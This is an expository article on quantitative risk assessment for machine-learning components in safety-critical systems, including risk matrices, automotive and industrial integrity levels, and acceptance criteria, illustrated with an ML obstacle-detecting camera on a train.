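# Quantitative risk assessment and risk reduction for machine-learning systems

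## What risk and residual risk mean for a machine-learning component

Quantitative risk assessment is the branch of safety engineering that estimates numerically how likely a technical system is to cause harm and how serious the harm would be. Engineers developed most of its methods for nuclear plants, aircraft and railways, whose parts were mechanical or electrical and whose software, when they had any, followed instructions written by programmers. In machine learning (ML), a training procedure instead adjusts a model until its outputs fit a collection of examples. An ML component is a part of a system whose behaviour was learned this way, such as the image classifier behind a car's emergency brake. Whoever installs one still has to say how much harm to expect from the whole system, how much of it the safeguards prevent, and why the remainder is acceptable.

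### Harm, hazard and risk

In one example system, a camera on a train films the line ahead, a classifier trained on labelled pictures flags anything that blocks the track, and the train brakes. *Harm* means injury to people or damage to anything else the operator wants to protect, such as the locomotive. A *hazard* is a condition of the system that can lead to harm, and the most important one here is an obstacle on the track that the system fails to report. This hazard does not always lead to harm, because the driver may see the obstacle in time, or it may be an empty cardboard box. *Risk* combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and *residual risk* is the risk that remains after the railway has applied its safeguards, such as a fence along the line and a lower speed limit in fog.

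*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) expresses risk as hazard divided by safeguards. In its example, the ocean is a hazard, and crossing it is much riskier in a rowboat than in a liner. Although the equation is not useful for calculation, it shows that adding safeguards reduces risk but never brings it to zero, so every system has some residual risk. Kaplan and Garrick also counted awareness as a safeguard, so a driver who knows that the car's camera works poorly in fog runs less risk than one who trusts it.

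In statistical learning theory, a model's "risk" is its average loss, or penalty for wrong answers, over the inputs it might receive. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by engineers from Airbus, SNCF, Thales and other organisations, note that this quantity has no relation to risk in the safety sense. Their example is a pedestrian detector in a car. Missing a pedestrian is catastrophic, while detecting one who isn't there causes an unnecessary emergency stop, which is less serious. The usual loss function counts both mistakes equally, so a model can have a low statistical risk even if most of its few mistakes are missed pedestrians.

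### Three questions

For Kaplan and Garrick a risk analysis answers three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each scenario sᵢ comes with a probability pᵢ and a measure of damage xᵢ, and the risk *is* the whole set of these triplets:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

For the railway camera, one year on one line might look like this. The figures are invented.

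| Scenario | Probability in the year | People hurt | Probability of at least this many hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train brakes hard for a shadow, a standing passenger falls | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2544 |
| Train hits an unreported branch | 0.05 | 2 | 0.0544 |
| Train hits an unreported tree trunk | 0.004 | 10 | 0.0044 |
| Train hits an unreported lorry on a crossing | 0.0004 | 100 | 0.0004 |

The last column adds up the probabilities from the bottom row, treating the scenarios as mutually exclusive. Plotting it against the damage gives what Kaplan and Garrick call the risk curve. They preferred to describe risk as probability *and* consequence, rather than the common probability *times* consequence. For example, multiplying gives 0.04 people hurt per year for both the trunk and the lorry, but a railway would prepare for them differently. The total over all four rows (0.38) comes mostly from falls and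 branches.

No such list of scenarios is complete. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 US analysis of nuclear accidents, worried about the scenarios it had missed. Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding a row for "other" scenarios and estimating its probability like that of any other row, using the evidence that no such scenario has happened so far. Decades of reactor operation provide meaningful evidence of this kind. A camera system with six months of service has far less, so its "other" row should have a higher probability.

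They also distinguished two things that are often both called probability. A frequency is the outcome of repeated trials, such as how often trains would hit something if the same year of traffic ran many times. A probability, in their usage, measures someone's confidence. Since nobody knows the frequency exactly, a full statement of risk includes both, for instance 90% confidence that an accident hurting ten or more people happens no more than once in a hundred years.

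### The assessment cycle

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists eight steps of a safety assessment, from hazard analysis to certification. In practice, the steps form a loop. Engineers identify the hazards, which include false alarms as well as missed obstacles, since emergency braking can throw people off their feet. They estimate the risk of each hazard and compare it with a criterion. Someone has to justify that criterion by the benefits of the system and the cost of reducing the risk further because, as Kaplan and Garrick argued, no risk is acceptable in isolation. If the estimate is too high, the engineers add a safeguard and estimate the risk again.

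If the first estimate is one collision with an unreported obstacle in fifty years and the criterion allows one in a thousand years, the safeguards have to cut the frequency by a factor of twenty. The second estimate has to confirm this reduction and include the safeguards' side effects, such as a doubling of false alarms from adding a second sensor. Once the estimate meets the criterion, the train enters service, and the operator continues to compare the estimated figures with actual events.

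*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Heidy Khlaaf, 2023) builds the same loop into a template for AI systems. Its columns list each hazard's risk index before and after mitigation, and assessors recalculate until they have eliminated "all undesirable risk". Because risk cannot be reduced to zero, this must mean that they stop when the residual risk meets the criterion.

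### What a learned component changes

The loop depends on someone being able to say what each part should do. A conventional part has a written functional specification. For an ML component, the National Academies observe, the specification is the set of training examples, which is always incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. Engineers rely on the model to behave smoothly, so that a picture "between" two training pictures gets an answer between theirs. The railway project team labelled several thousand pictures without writing down what an obstacle is, so training determined whether the model counts a sofa or a drifting plastic sheet as one.

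An ML component's mistakes are also hard to foresee. One classifier meant to tell bears from dogs relied on snow in the background to identify bears. Training favours common cases at the expense of rare ones, which is a problem for a railway, where the track is usually empty and obstacles are rare. Human annotators also misplace some bounding boxes. The National Academies conclude that ML-based perception will never be perfect and that the system's design must allow for its errors.

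Delseny and colleagues decide how to control a model's errors by comparing its uncertainty with the risk the system is allowed to carry. If the uncertainty is far lower, ordinary engineering faults dominate and the existing standards suffice. If the two are of the same order, engineers must control model errors and engineering faults together. If the uncertainty is far higher, stricter development rules for the model will not help, and something independent of the model has to catch its errors. A railway camera will usually fall into this last case, given the error rates that the National Academies describe.

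The error rate also depends on the conditions of use. The *operating domain* is the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work, such as one line, by day, at up to 100 km/h. The *operational profile* is how often each kind of input occurs there. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs in use and those in training or testing, and it can raise the error rate even if the model hasn't changed. The National Academies trace it to several causes. The training data may leave out part of the domain, or they may come from a simulator because real obstacles are scarce. Cases that were rare in training may also become common in use. For example, a medical imaging model trained at a university hospital does worse at a hospital that treats military veterans.

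A railway could try to detect such departures and stop relying on the camera when they occur, but the detector would often be another learned component with its own errors. Relying on its measured accuracy also means assuming that the unusual inputs in the test set resemble those the system will encounter after deployment. The National Academies point out that no one can check this assumption beforehand.

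In *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025) treat the resulting mistakes as a new class of failure, which they call "reasoning failures". They include these failures in a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability at each node. This assumes that it makes sense to assign a probability of failure to a machine-learning component. Safety engineers have disputed the same assumption for ordinary software since the 1970s.

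### Systematic faults and random inputs

Khlaaf's objection starts from two tools for analysing failures. Failure modes and effects analysis goes through the parts of a system, lists the ways each can fail and traces the effects. A fault tree starts from a hazard and works back through AND and OR gates to the combinations of failures that would cause it. Both suit hardware, whose parts wear out or break at random and at rates that manufacturers have measured. Software fails because of mistakes in its design, such as letting two threads wrongly access the same variable at once, and only a change of design removes the cause. The car-safety standard ISO 26262 calls such failures systematic. Khlaaf argues that measuring them as if they were random is technically infeasible and draws attention away from the design flaws that produce them.

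Makers of conventional software can instead apply stricter development and checking techniques to programs on which more depends. Khlaaf doubts that this works for ML, because a model's design fixes "how it learns, but not what it will learn", so careful design gives no assurance about behaviour. This part of the argument is strong, but Khlaaf's own template still multiplies severity by likelihood, and the paper leaves aside how to determine the likelihood. Assessors who cannot estimate a likelihood cannot recalculate the index after adding a safeguard, so they cannot complete the loop.

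The software-reliability school replies that systematic failures of a program call for probability, just as the failures of a relay do. According to Littlewood and Strigini, in *Software Reliability and Dependability* (2000), "systematic" refers to the mechanism by which a fault shows itself: a program that failed on one input will fail on it again until someone repairs it. But users experience the failure process, the sequence of failures over time. That process is uncertain because nobody can predict all future inputs and nobody knows which untried ones will trigger a fault.

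The railway camera fits this description. With its parameters frozen, the classifier always gives the same answer to the same picture, but no one can predict which pictures it will receive on next week's journeys or which it will get wrong. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) applies the same reasoning to a camera-based emergency brake. It describes the detector as deterministic and systematic, defines its probability of failure as the long-run share of wrong responses to randomly drawn images, and enters the result in a fault tree. Delseny and colleagues go further and argue that ML is itself random, partly because a model is sensitive to small fluctuations in its training data. Training is random in this sense, because a different sample would give a different model, but this does not make the finished model's answers random. They need not be random for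 the model to have a probability of failure, since that probability comes from the inputs.

Daniels and Tudor (2022) gave counter-examples to the argument in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. A program with a 16-bit counter runs correctly 65,535 times and fails on the next run, when the counter wraps round to zero. A program that mishandles leap days, started on 1 March 2016, runs for 35,040 hours before it fails on 29 February 2020. Standards also disagree on this issue. IEC 61508, the general industrial standard, accepts statistical testing of software, while the aviation standard DO-178C assigns software no failure rate.

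Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replied that both programs break conditions that any such calculation requires. Each trial must be defined, with a known starting state and a result that is either success or failure. The outcome must not depend on earlier trials, and the probability of success must stay the same, which requires a fixed operational profile. Resetting the memory before each trial stops the counter from carrying over between trials. In the leap-day program, the date is an input, so a number calculated from tests that never included 29 February is not valid for that day.

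Ladkin's reply is logically correct but harder to apply to a learned component. A programmer can find out that a program reads the date, but nobody had listed snow among the inputs that mattered to the classifier of bears and dogs. If a railway tested its camera only in summer, the camera may have the same problem as the leap-year program without the railway knowing it.

Independence is a further difficulty. Bishop found in *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles* that faults tend to occupy connected regions of the input space. The probability of failure therefore does not stay constant when successive inputs are similar, as successive camera frames are. If a classifier missed an obstacle in one frame out of ten and the frames were independent, it would miss three in a row once in a thousand times. But if it misses a dark coat against dark ballast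 in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next two, so the chance of three misses in a row stays near one in ten. The emergency-brake analysis uses a constant miss probability per image and notes that its network keeps no memory of earlier frames. This removes the counter problem, but the frames themselves are still similar, so a safer choice of trial for the railway is one whole approach to one obstacle.

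Part of the disagreement is about wording. In an exchange on a safety engineers' mailing list, Tudor granted that the environment is almost certainly random and objected only to saying that the software has a reliability. Littlewood (2015), in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, offered to speak instead of the reliability of a "(software, environment) pair". The phrase suits ML components because their failure rate depends on where they are used. In an example from Delseny and colleagues, a model fails on one obstacle in a thousand. In a city, with an obstacle every minute, that gives 60 × 10⁻³ = 0.06 failures per hour. In the countryside, with one an hour, it gives 0.001. The same model's failure rate therefore differs sixtyfold, assuming that country obstacles are no harder to recognise. It remains in dispute whether anyone can show that test inputs represent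 the real ones. Tockey (2015), summing up the positions in the same discussion, thought that this could not be assessed at the time.

Statistical testing has shown that software meets a reliability target where the inputs are well understood and the target is modest. Littlewood and Strigini report in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* (2022) that the software in the primary protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor had to fail no more than once in a thousand demands, and that testing eventually demonstrated this with high confidence. They concede that no one can demonstrate the extreme targets of civil aviation, around 10⁻⁹, before a system enters service.

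So a probability of failure is legitimate for the railway camera if it comes with a definition of the trial, a model version and an operational profile. Khlaaf's main proposal, a written operating domain for each use of an AI system, supplies part of that profile, but the frequencies still have to come from observation. Khlaaf is also right that the number leaves out information engineers need. They can't see from a rate of one missed obstacle in a thousand that most of the misses were people in dark clothing. To find that out and know what to fix, they have to examine the misses one at a time.

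## Risk matrices and integrity levels

A railway has to decide which hazards deserve the most work before it has measured how often its camera misses an obstacle. Engineers usually make this decision with ratings. A *risk matrix* is a table that gives a rating, such as "High", for each pair of severity and likelihood categories. An *integrity level* is a grade of required safety performance, which determines how strictly engineers must develop the safeguards against a hazard.

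### The military matrix

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012) sorts mishaps into four severity categories. A mishap is catastrophic if it could kill someone or cost at least $10 million, critical if it could put three people in hospital or cost at least $1 million, and marginal if it could make someone miss a day of work or cost at least $100,000. Anything less severe is negligible.

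| Probability level | Example band | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 10⁻¹ or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | below 10⁻⁶ | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

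The bands come from an appendix that offers them as an example. Programmes may use other numbers but must document them.

In the railway example, the probability that a train hits an unreported lorry in a year is 0.0004. The collision could kill, so its severity is catastrophic, and 0.0004 falls in the "Remote" band, so the rating is Serious. However, the verbal definitions of the probability levels refer to the life of an item. Over thirty years of service, the probability is 1 − (1 − 0.0004)³⁰ ≈ 0.012, which is "Probable" and raises the rating for the same train to High.

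The "Remote" band spans a factor of a thousand, while the two bands above it each span a factor of ten. According to a presentation to the NDIA, the US defence industry's association, the committee that set the numbers had too few levels to make every band a factor of ten. It jumped from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ because one in a million sounded out of reach.

The Department of Defense requires programmes to rate software with a second table, in addition to the one that combines severity and probability. The second table combines severity with the software's degree of control, because the probability that a single software function will fail is "difficult at best" to determine. Software is "autonomous" if nothing could safely intervene once it acts, and "semi-autonomous" if independent safety mechanisms have time to intervene. For a catastrophic hazard, both categories give a criticality index of 1, the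 strictest. The railway camera would therefore get a 1 whether or not an independent mechanism could still stop the train. The team would have to analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth.

The index does not itself measure risk, but it determines the risk level a programme must record if it leaves out required tasks. At index 1, that level is High, and the programme's manager must either pay for the tasks or seek formal acceptance of the risk. This rule is awkward for a learned component because its requirements exist mainly as training images.

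Another table in the standard's guidance suits such a component better. It rates the risk of a software defect that could contribute to a catastrophic mishap by the number of independent interlocks or human actions that could still prevent the mishap: High with none, Serious with one, Medium with two and Low with three. An assessor can count these without knowing the model's error rate, although the count means little if one cause can defeat several of them. A September 2023 revision keeps AI within the general process, and AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* lists AI and autonomous weapons among the things whose hazards programmes must assess.

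### ASILs for cars

Under the car standard ISO 26262, an assessor imagines a malfunction in a particular driving situation and ranks it on three scales. Severity runs from S1 (light injuries) to S3 (probably fatal). Exposure runs from E1 (very rare situations) to E4 (more than a tenth of driving time). Controllability runs from C1, where almost any driver could avoid the harm, to C3, where more than one in ten could not. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) explains that the assessor adds up the ranks to get the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL).

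| S + E + C | 6 or less | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | QM | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |

QM stands for quality management and means that ordinary quality control is enough.

Suppose a camera-based emergency brake mistakes a shadow on a motorway for a pedestrian and stops the car in front of another. The crash could kill someone (S3), and the driver behind can do little to avoid it (C3). If the team describes the situation as "driving on a motorway", the exposure is E4, the three numbers add up to 10 and the brake needs ASIL D. Adding "with a car close behind" may narrow the situation to a few per cent of driving time, which would lower the exposure to E3 and the rating to ASIL C.

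Such wording can greatly affect development costs. Krisper, whose background is in automotive safety, estimates that going from level D to level C saves half the development effort. The standard's examples are also ambiguous. A situation gets E2 if it occurs "a few times a year" for most drivers and E3 if it occurs once a month or more for an average driver, so one that occurs six times a year could get either rank. Assessors may also judge exposure by how often a situation occurs or by how long it lasts, and the two can give different ranks.

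An Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) grades the consequences of a failure. It does not account for how often a braking system's camera detects a pedestrian who isn't there, so it sets a requirement for the system without estimating its risk. ISO 26262 does set hourly limits, such as 10⁻⁸ for ASIL D, but only for random hardware failures.

### SILs for industry and rail

IEC 61508 assigns a failure rate to each safety integrity level (SIL). The middle column of the table below is for functions needed no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown. The last column is for functions needed more often or all the time.

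| Level | Probability of dangerous failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Suppose trains on a quiet line would hit an obstacle once in 50 years without the camera, and the railway's target is once in 1,000 years. The camera may then fail at most 50/1000 = 0.05 of the times it is needed, which is a SIL 1 requirement.

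The same device can have different levels in the two columns. A camera that misses one obstacle in 500 has a failure probability of 0.002, which meets the figure for SIL 2 on the quiet line. On a line with an obstacle every month, the last column applies. There the camera fails 12 × 0.002 = 0.024 times a year, or about 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour, which meets only the figure for SIL 1.

### Development methods that assume a written specification

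For a relay, engineers can compare a measured failure rate with the table. For software, IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 rely mainly on development methods. They list methods for each level, and a team that has applied those for the required level may claim it. Khlaaf calls this approach "Production Excellence" and says that techniques such as static analysis, formal verification and comprehensive testing do not transfer to ML models.

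The verification methods that integrity levels require do not transfer to machine learning because they compare a program with a written specification. A reviewer can trace the requirement "brake if the object is taller than 20 cm" to the lines of code that implement it, but a neural network that classifies objects on a railway has no such lines. At the higher levels, testers also have to show that their tests exercised the branches of the code. A single photograph runs almost all the code of a typical neural network, so full coverage does not show which photographs the network gets wrong.

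A team could therefore apply every method listed for SIL 3 and still have a camera that misses one obstacle in ten. The SIL 3 label would correctly describe the team's methods, but the camera's failure probability would be at least a hundred times what the table gives for that level.

The ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. It sorts AI technologies into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. Class II needs additional methods to cover what those standards lack, and no known set of methods is enough for Class III. The report describes methods and risk factors but imposes no requirements.

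In December 2024 ISO published PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles. It covers an AI component's safety requirements, the quality of its data, and the argument that the vehicle is safe. It builds on ISO 26262 and on ISO 21448, which deals with harm that occurs without any malfunction, such as when a working detector misses a pedestrian.

ISO and IEC are also drafting a specification that sets requirements, TS 22440. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's entry for Part 1, lists the same three uses of AI as the technical report and specifies that engineers should use Part 1 with the applicable functional-safety standards. Part 1 will therefore supplement the SIL and ASIL schemes. BSI, the British standards body, notes that the series will include details specific to machine learning. Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI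 systems* will contain worked examples, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026.

### Scoring failure modes in the development pipeline

Since an ML component's faults often originate in its data, some engineers rate the steps of development instead of the finished component. Torc, a developer of self-driving trucks, has adapted failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) to the machine-learning pipeline. In the usual form of FMEA, the team scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the scores to get a "risk priority number" of up to 1,000. Some rows for the railway camera might look like this, with invented scores.

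| Step | Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting pictures | No pictures taken in snow | 9 | 3 | 2 | 54 |
| Labelling | Annotators overlook people half hidden by signal posts | 9 | 5 | 8 | 360 |
| Splitting the data | Frames from one journey end up in both training and test sets | 6 | 7 | 4 | 168 |

Such a table is useful mainly for its first two columns. Unlike an error rate alone, each row helps the reader identify a remedy, such as having a second annotator label every picture or splitting the data by journey.

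The products of these scores are much less reliable. Krisper points out that the scores are ordinal, meaning they give only an order, like places in a race, and that multiplication has no defined meaning for them. Suppose one hazard has the highest of five severity ranks and the lowest frequency rank, and another has the second-lowest severity rank and the middle frequency rank. If the ranks are numbered 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the products are 5 × 1 = 5 and 2 × 3 = 6, so the second hazard ranks higher. Some schemes number the same ranks 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which gives 16 × 1 = 16 and 2 × 4 = 8, so the first hazard ranks higher.

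Adding ranks, as ISO 26262 does, is easier to defend. Krisper describes the standard's scales as logarithmic. If each step up a scale multiplies the underlying quantity by roughly the same factor, adding ranks amounts to multiplying the quantities.

Krisper also objects to the detection score. If the railway buys a tool that finds mislabelled pictures, the detection score in the second row might fall from 8 to 2 and the product from 360 to 90, but people behind signal posts are no safer until someone corrects the labels and retrains the model.

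### How a matrix misranks risks

Risk matrices combine ordinal categories, even though they seem to avoid arithmetic. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined their mathematical properties and concluded that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Many pairs share a cell or a rating, and the matrix ranks some others in the wrong order.

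Krisper repeats an example of the second problem, based on an earlier edition of the military standard. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both spills get the highest frequency rating. The small spill has negligible severity and is rated Medium risk, while the large one is rated High risk. But the small spills add up to 1 × 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds, a week.

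The current edition can also give a higher rating to a risk with a lower expected cost. A $10 million loss with a probability of two in a million is catastrophic and remote, so it is rated Serious, although its expected cost is $20. A $90,000 loss with a probability of 0.009 is negligible and occasional, so it is rated Low, two grades below Serious, although its expected cost is $810, about forty times as much.

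Risk matrices perform worst when severe hazards are rare and mild ones are common. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, consider this the normal situation, because safety work has already made the worst accidents infrequent. They present Cox's demonstration, which uses a two-by-two matrix. Severity and frequency both run from 0 to 1, with the dividing lines at 0.5, and frequency equals 0.75 minus severity.

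A hazard with severity 0.3 then has frequency 0.45. Both are below 0.5, so the rating is Low, and the risk is 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.135. A hazard with severity 0.1 has frequency 0.65 and a rating of Medium, but its risk is only 0.065. Along the whole line, no Medium hazard has a risk above 0.125 and no Low hazard has one below it. Cox calls matrices in this situation "worse than useless", because using the matrix to decide whether a Medium or a Low hazard is worse always gives the wrong answer, while a coin toss would be right half the time.

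Recolouring a risk matrix helps only a little. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) goes through Cox's proof that a three-by-three matrix has only one acceptable colouring. Cox requires that every red hazard be riskier than every green one, that no small change take a hazard straight from green to red, and that equal risks share a colour as far as possible. The left column and bottom row must then be green, the top right cell red and the rest yellow. If both axes run from 0 to 1, a green hazard can have a risk as high as 1/3 × 1 = 0.33, while the middle cell, which is yellow, includes risks as low as 1/3 × 1/3 = 0.11. The ranges overlap because lines of equal risk are curves, which the edges of rectangular cells cannot follow.

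This argument assumes that risk is frequency times severity. Kaplan and Garrick, who preferred to keep the two separate, would not call every reversal a mistake. An organisation that can absorb a loss of $90,000 but would be ruined by one of $10 million has good reason to rank the larger loss first. This does not justify the width of the probability bands. If the probability of the $10 million loss rose from two in a million to nine in ten thousand, the expected cost would rise from $20 to $9,000, but the rating would still be Serious.

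### Choosing the event

A rating also depends on which event the probability refers to. Khlaaf gives the example of a language model whose biased output harms some groups more than others, and rates the likelihood as "Occasional", a band from 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹. Khlaaf does not specify whether this probability is per conversation, per user or per year. If it is per conversation, a million conversations could mean anywhere from a thousand to a hundred thousand harmful ones.

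The choice of unit, such as per interaction or per year, can affect the rating even more than the choice of probability band. Suppose a chatbot contributes to a death in one in 10⁸ interactions. By the military bands this is "Improbable", so the rating is Medium. If the chatbot has a billion interactions a year, the expected number of deaths is 10⁹ × 10⁻⁸ = 10. At least one death this year is then practically certain, so the rating is High.

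Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, call the exploitation of such choices "risk hacking". The Act defines risk much as safety engineers do, but the EU has published no method for calculating it. Providers assess their own systems, and a provider whose product is on the high-risk list can avoid the mandatory requirements by concluding that the product poses no significant risk. Gasiola and colleagues describe this incentive but report no case of a provider acting on it. They suggest requiring risk estimates under several definitions of the event.

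They also point out that if a provider estimates the probability of harm by counting observed harms, collecting less data makes an estimate of zero more likely. A regulator could reverse this incentive to collect less data by requiring an upper confidence bound instead, because the bound rises when there is less data.

Gasiola and colleagues also compare ways of combining probability with severity. *Expected risk* is the sum of probability times severity over all harmful events. A *severity-first* assessor discards every harm below a severity threshold and estimates probabilities only for the rest. In the railway example, passengers' falls are expected to hurt 0.2 people per year, and the tree trunk and the lorry 0.04 each. Discarding hazards below 0.15 expected injuries per year would leave only the falls, while discarding those that hurt fewer than ten people would leave only the trunk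 and the lorry.

They conclude that the Act leans towards assessing severity first. For example, it prohibits most real-time biometric identification by police in public places, however likely the harm. But a severity threshold can miss harm that accumulates. In one of their examples, each post on a social network may affect a user's mental health only slightly, but the effects add up. A severity-first assessor who looked at single posts would discard the risk at the first step, so this method also depends on choosing the right event.

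Companies that develop the most advanced AI models often leave their risk categories undefined. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve such companies, and none reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition.

### Matrices as a screening tool

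Supporters of risk matrices say they are a quick way to sort hazards early in a project, when few numbers are available. The current military matrix does this narrower task well. With the example bands and losses measured in dollars, every High hazard has an expected cost of at least $10,000, and every Low hazard has one below $1,000. A hazard that is both more likely and more severe than another never gets a lower rating.

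Vatanpour and colleagues tested a matrix on twelve infections that people in Canada could catch from blood transfusions. Severity and frequency were negatively correlated (−0.81), the condition that Cox warned about, but the matrix still separated the medium risks from the low ones. Epstein-Barr virus, rated medium, had a calculated risk of 90, while the highest calculated risk among the infections rated low was 3. None of the infections fell in the middle of the matrix, which made the real data an easy test. The matrix rated smaller risks above larger ones only when the researchers added artificial hazards there. The low category alone covered risks from 0.003 to 3, a factor of a thousand. Vatanpour and colleagues recommend keeping matrices as a way to start a discussion, as long as the result isn't treated as the decision.

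Krisper would abandon matrices and have assessors estimate a range for each quantity, then combine the ranges by simulation. This preserves the uncertainty that a category hides, but it still depends on the assessors' estimates. Wolters Kluwer, an information-services company, argues that the time teams spend debating whether a likelihood is a 3 or a 4 would be better spent working out accident scenarios and checking the critical controls. Cox asks users to treat matrices with caution and explain the judgements built into them, but does not reject them.

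For the railway, a matrix is enough to decide that a camera housing that might scratch the paintwork needs no further analysis. A hazard that could kill, or whose rating depends on the choice of unit, needs an estimated frequency with the unit stated. The collision with the lorry is one such hazard. It was rated Serious when its frequency was given per year and High when it was given over the life of the train.

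## How the acceptable level of risk is set

Once a railway has estimated how often its trains will hit an obstacle, it needs a limit to compare the estimate with. Earlier examples assumed a limit, such as one collision in a thousand years. Safety engineers derive limits from the record of the existing system, the background death rate, the performance of human operators or the benefits of the product. These starting points can give very different limits for the same train.

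### At least as safe as the existing system

Under the principle usually called GAMAB, a new system is acceptable if its total risk is no higher than that of the system it replaces. The name comes from French railways and is short for *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("overall at least as good"). English texts sometimes use GALE, "globally at least equivalent". Since only the total counts, one hazard may grow if others shrink enough. For example, a driverless train that sometimes brakes for shadows could injure a few more standing passengers and still be acceptable if it prevented enough harm on the track.

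The European Commission applied the same idea to whole networks in its decision on common safety targets, which aims to ensure that railway safety does not decline in any member state. For a single change, such as removing the driver, EU Regulation 402/2013 offers three ways to show that a risk is acceptable. The railway can follow an established code of practice, compare the new system with a similar one that has proved safe enough, or estimate the risk explicitly.

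Tagiew and Balaji (2025) argue in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* that a human driver can serve as the similar reference system. The regulation requires the reference system to have similar functions and interfaces to the system being assessed and to work in similar conditions. Specialists agree that an ordinary colour camera is similar enough to the eye. A system with a different kind of input would need another reference system or an explicit risk estimate.

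Train drivers set a low standard for avoiding collisions. *Analysing Railway Accidents* (Lahneche, Haag and colleagues, 2024) estimates from two years of accidents in one European region that drivers can avoid about 28% of collisions in good visibility and about 12% in all conditions. Braking distance probably explains much of this. At 100 km/h, a train braking at 1 m/s² needs about 390 metres to stop. In German field experiments cited by Tagiew and Balaji, drivers first saw a person at a median distance of 240 metres by day and less than 60 metres at night.

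Suppose that trains on one line would kill 0.5 people a year if they never braked for anyone, and that drivers reduce this to 0.44 by avoiding 12% of the collisions. GAMAB therefore allows driverless trains on that line 0.44 deaths a year, so their cameras have to prevent only 12% of collisions. *Is it safe enough?* (van Veen, 2014) points out that the method assumes the present situation is safe. On a railway, that safety comes largely from fences and level-crossing barriers, so the comparison holds only if they stay in place.

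### A limit on each person's risk

Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) starts from the death rate of the age group least likely to die. The railway standard EN 50126 puts the relevant rate for children aged 5 to 15 in developed countries at 2 × 10⁻⁴ a year, and a new system should not add noticeably to it. This usually means adding at most 5%, or 2 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.05 = 10⁻⁵ deaths per person per year. Global Railway Review, a trade journal, accordingly describes MEM as a limit on individual risk.

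If 2,000 people regularly walk across the line and share the risk equally, MEM allows 2,000 × 10⁻⁵ = 0.02 deaths a year. The camera then has to prevent 96% of collisions, compared with 12% under GAMAB. If 100,000 people shared the same risk, MEM would allow one death a year. That is more than would occur if trains never braked, so the camera would not have to prevent any collisions.

The minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) criterion limits the risk to each individual, so it can allow a large total risk across a population. *Risk acceptance criteria for railway* (Fang, 2022) therefore distinguishes individual risk from societal risk. Engineers usually plot societal risk as the frequency of accidents against the number of deaths. Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve is a plot of this kind.

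The EU regulation itself also sets a limit. In the version van Veen quotes, if the failure of a technical system could directly cause a catastrophe, the railway need not reduce the risk further as long as the system fails no more than once in 10⁹ operating hours. The table compares the three limits for a line whose trains run 20,000 hours a year. It assumes that the authority counts one death as a catastrophe.

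| Limit | Deaths allowed per year | Per operating hour | Collisions the camera must prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAMAB, compared with drivers | 0.44 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 12% |
| MEM, 2,000 people exposed | 0.02 | 10⁻⁶ | 96% |
| EU criterion for technical systems | 0.00002 | 10⁻⁹ | 99.996% |

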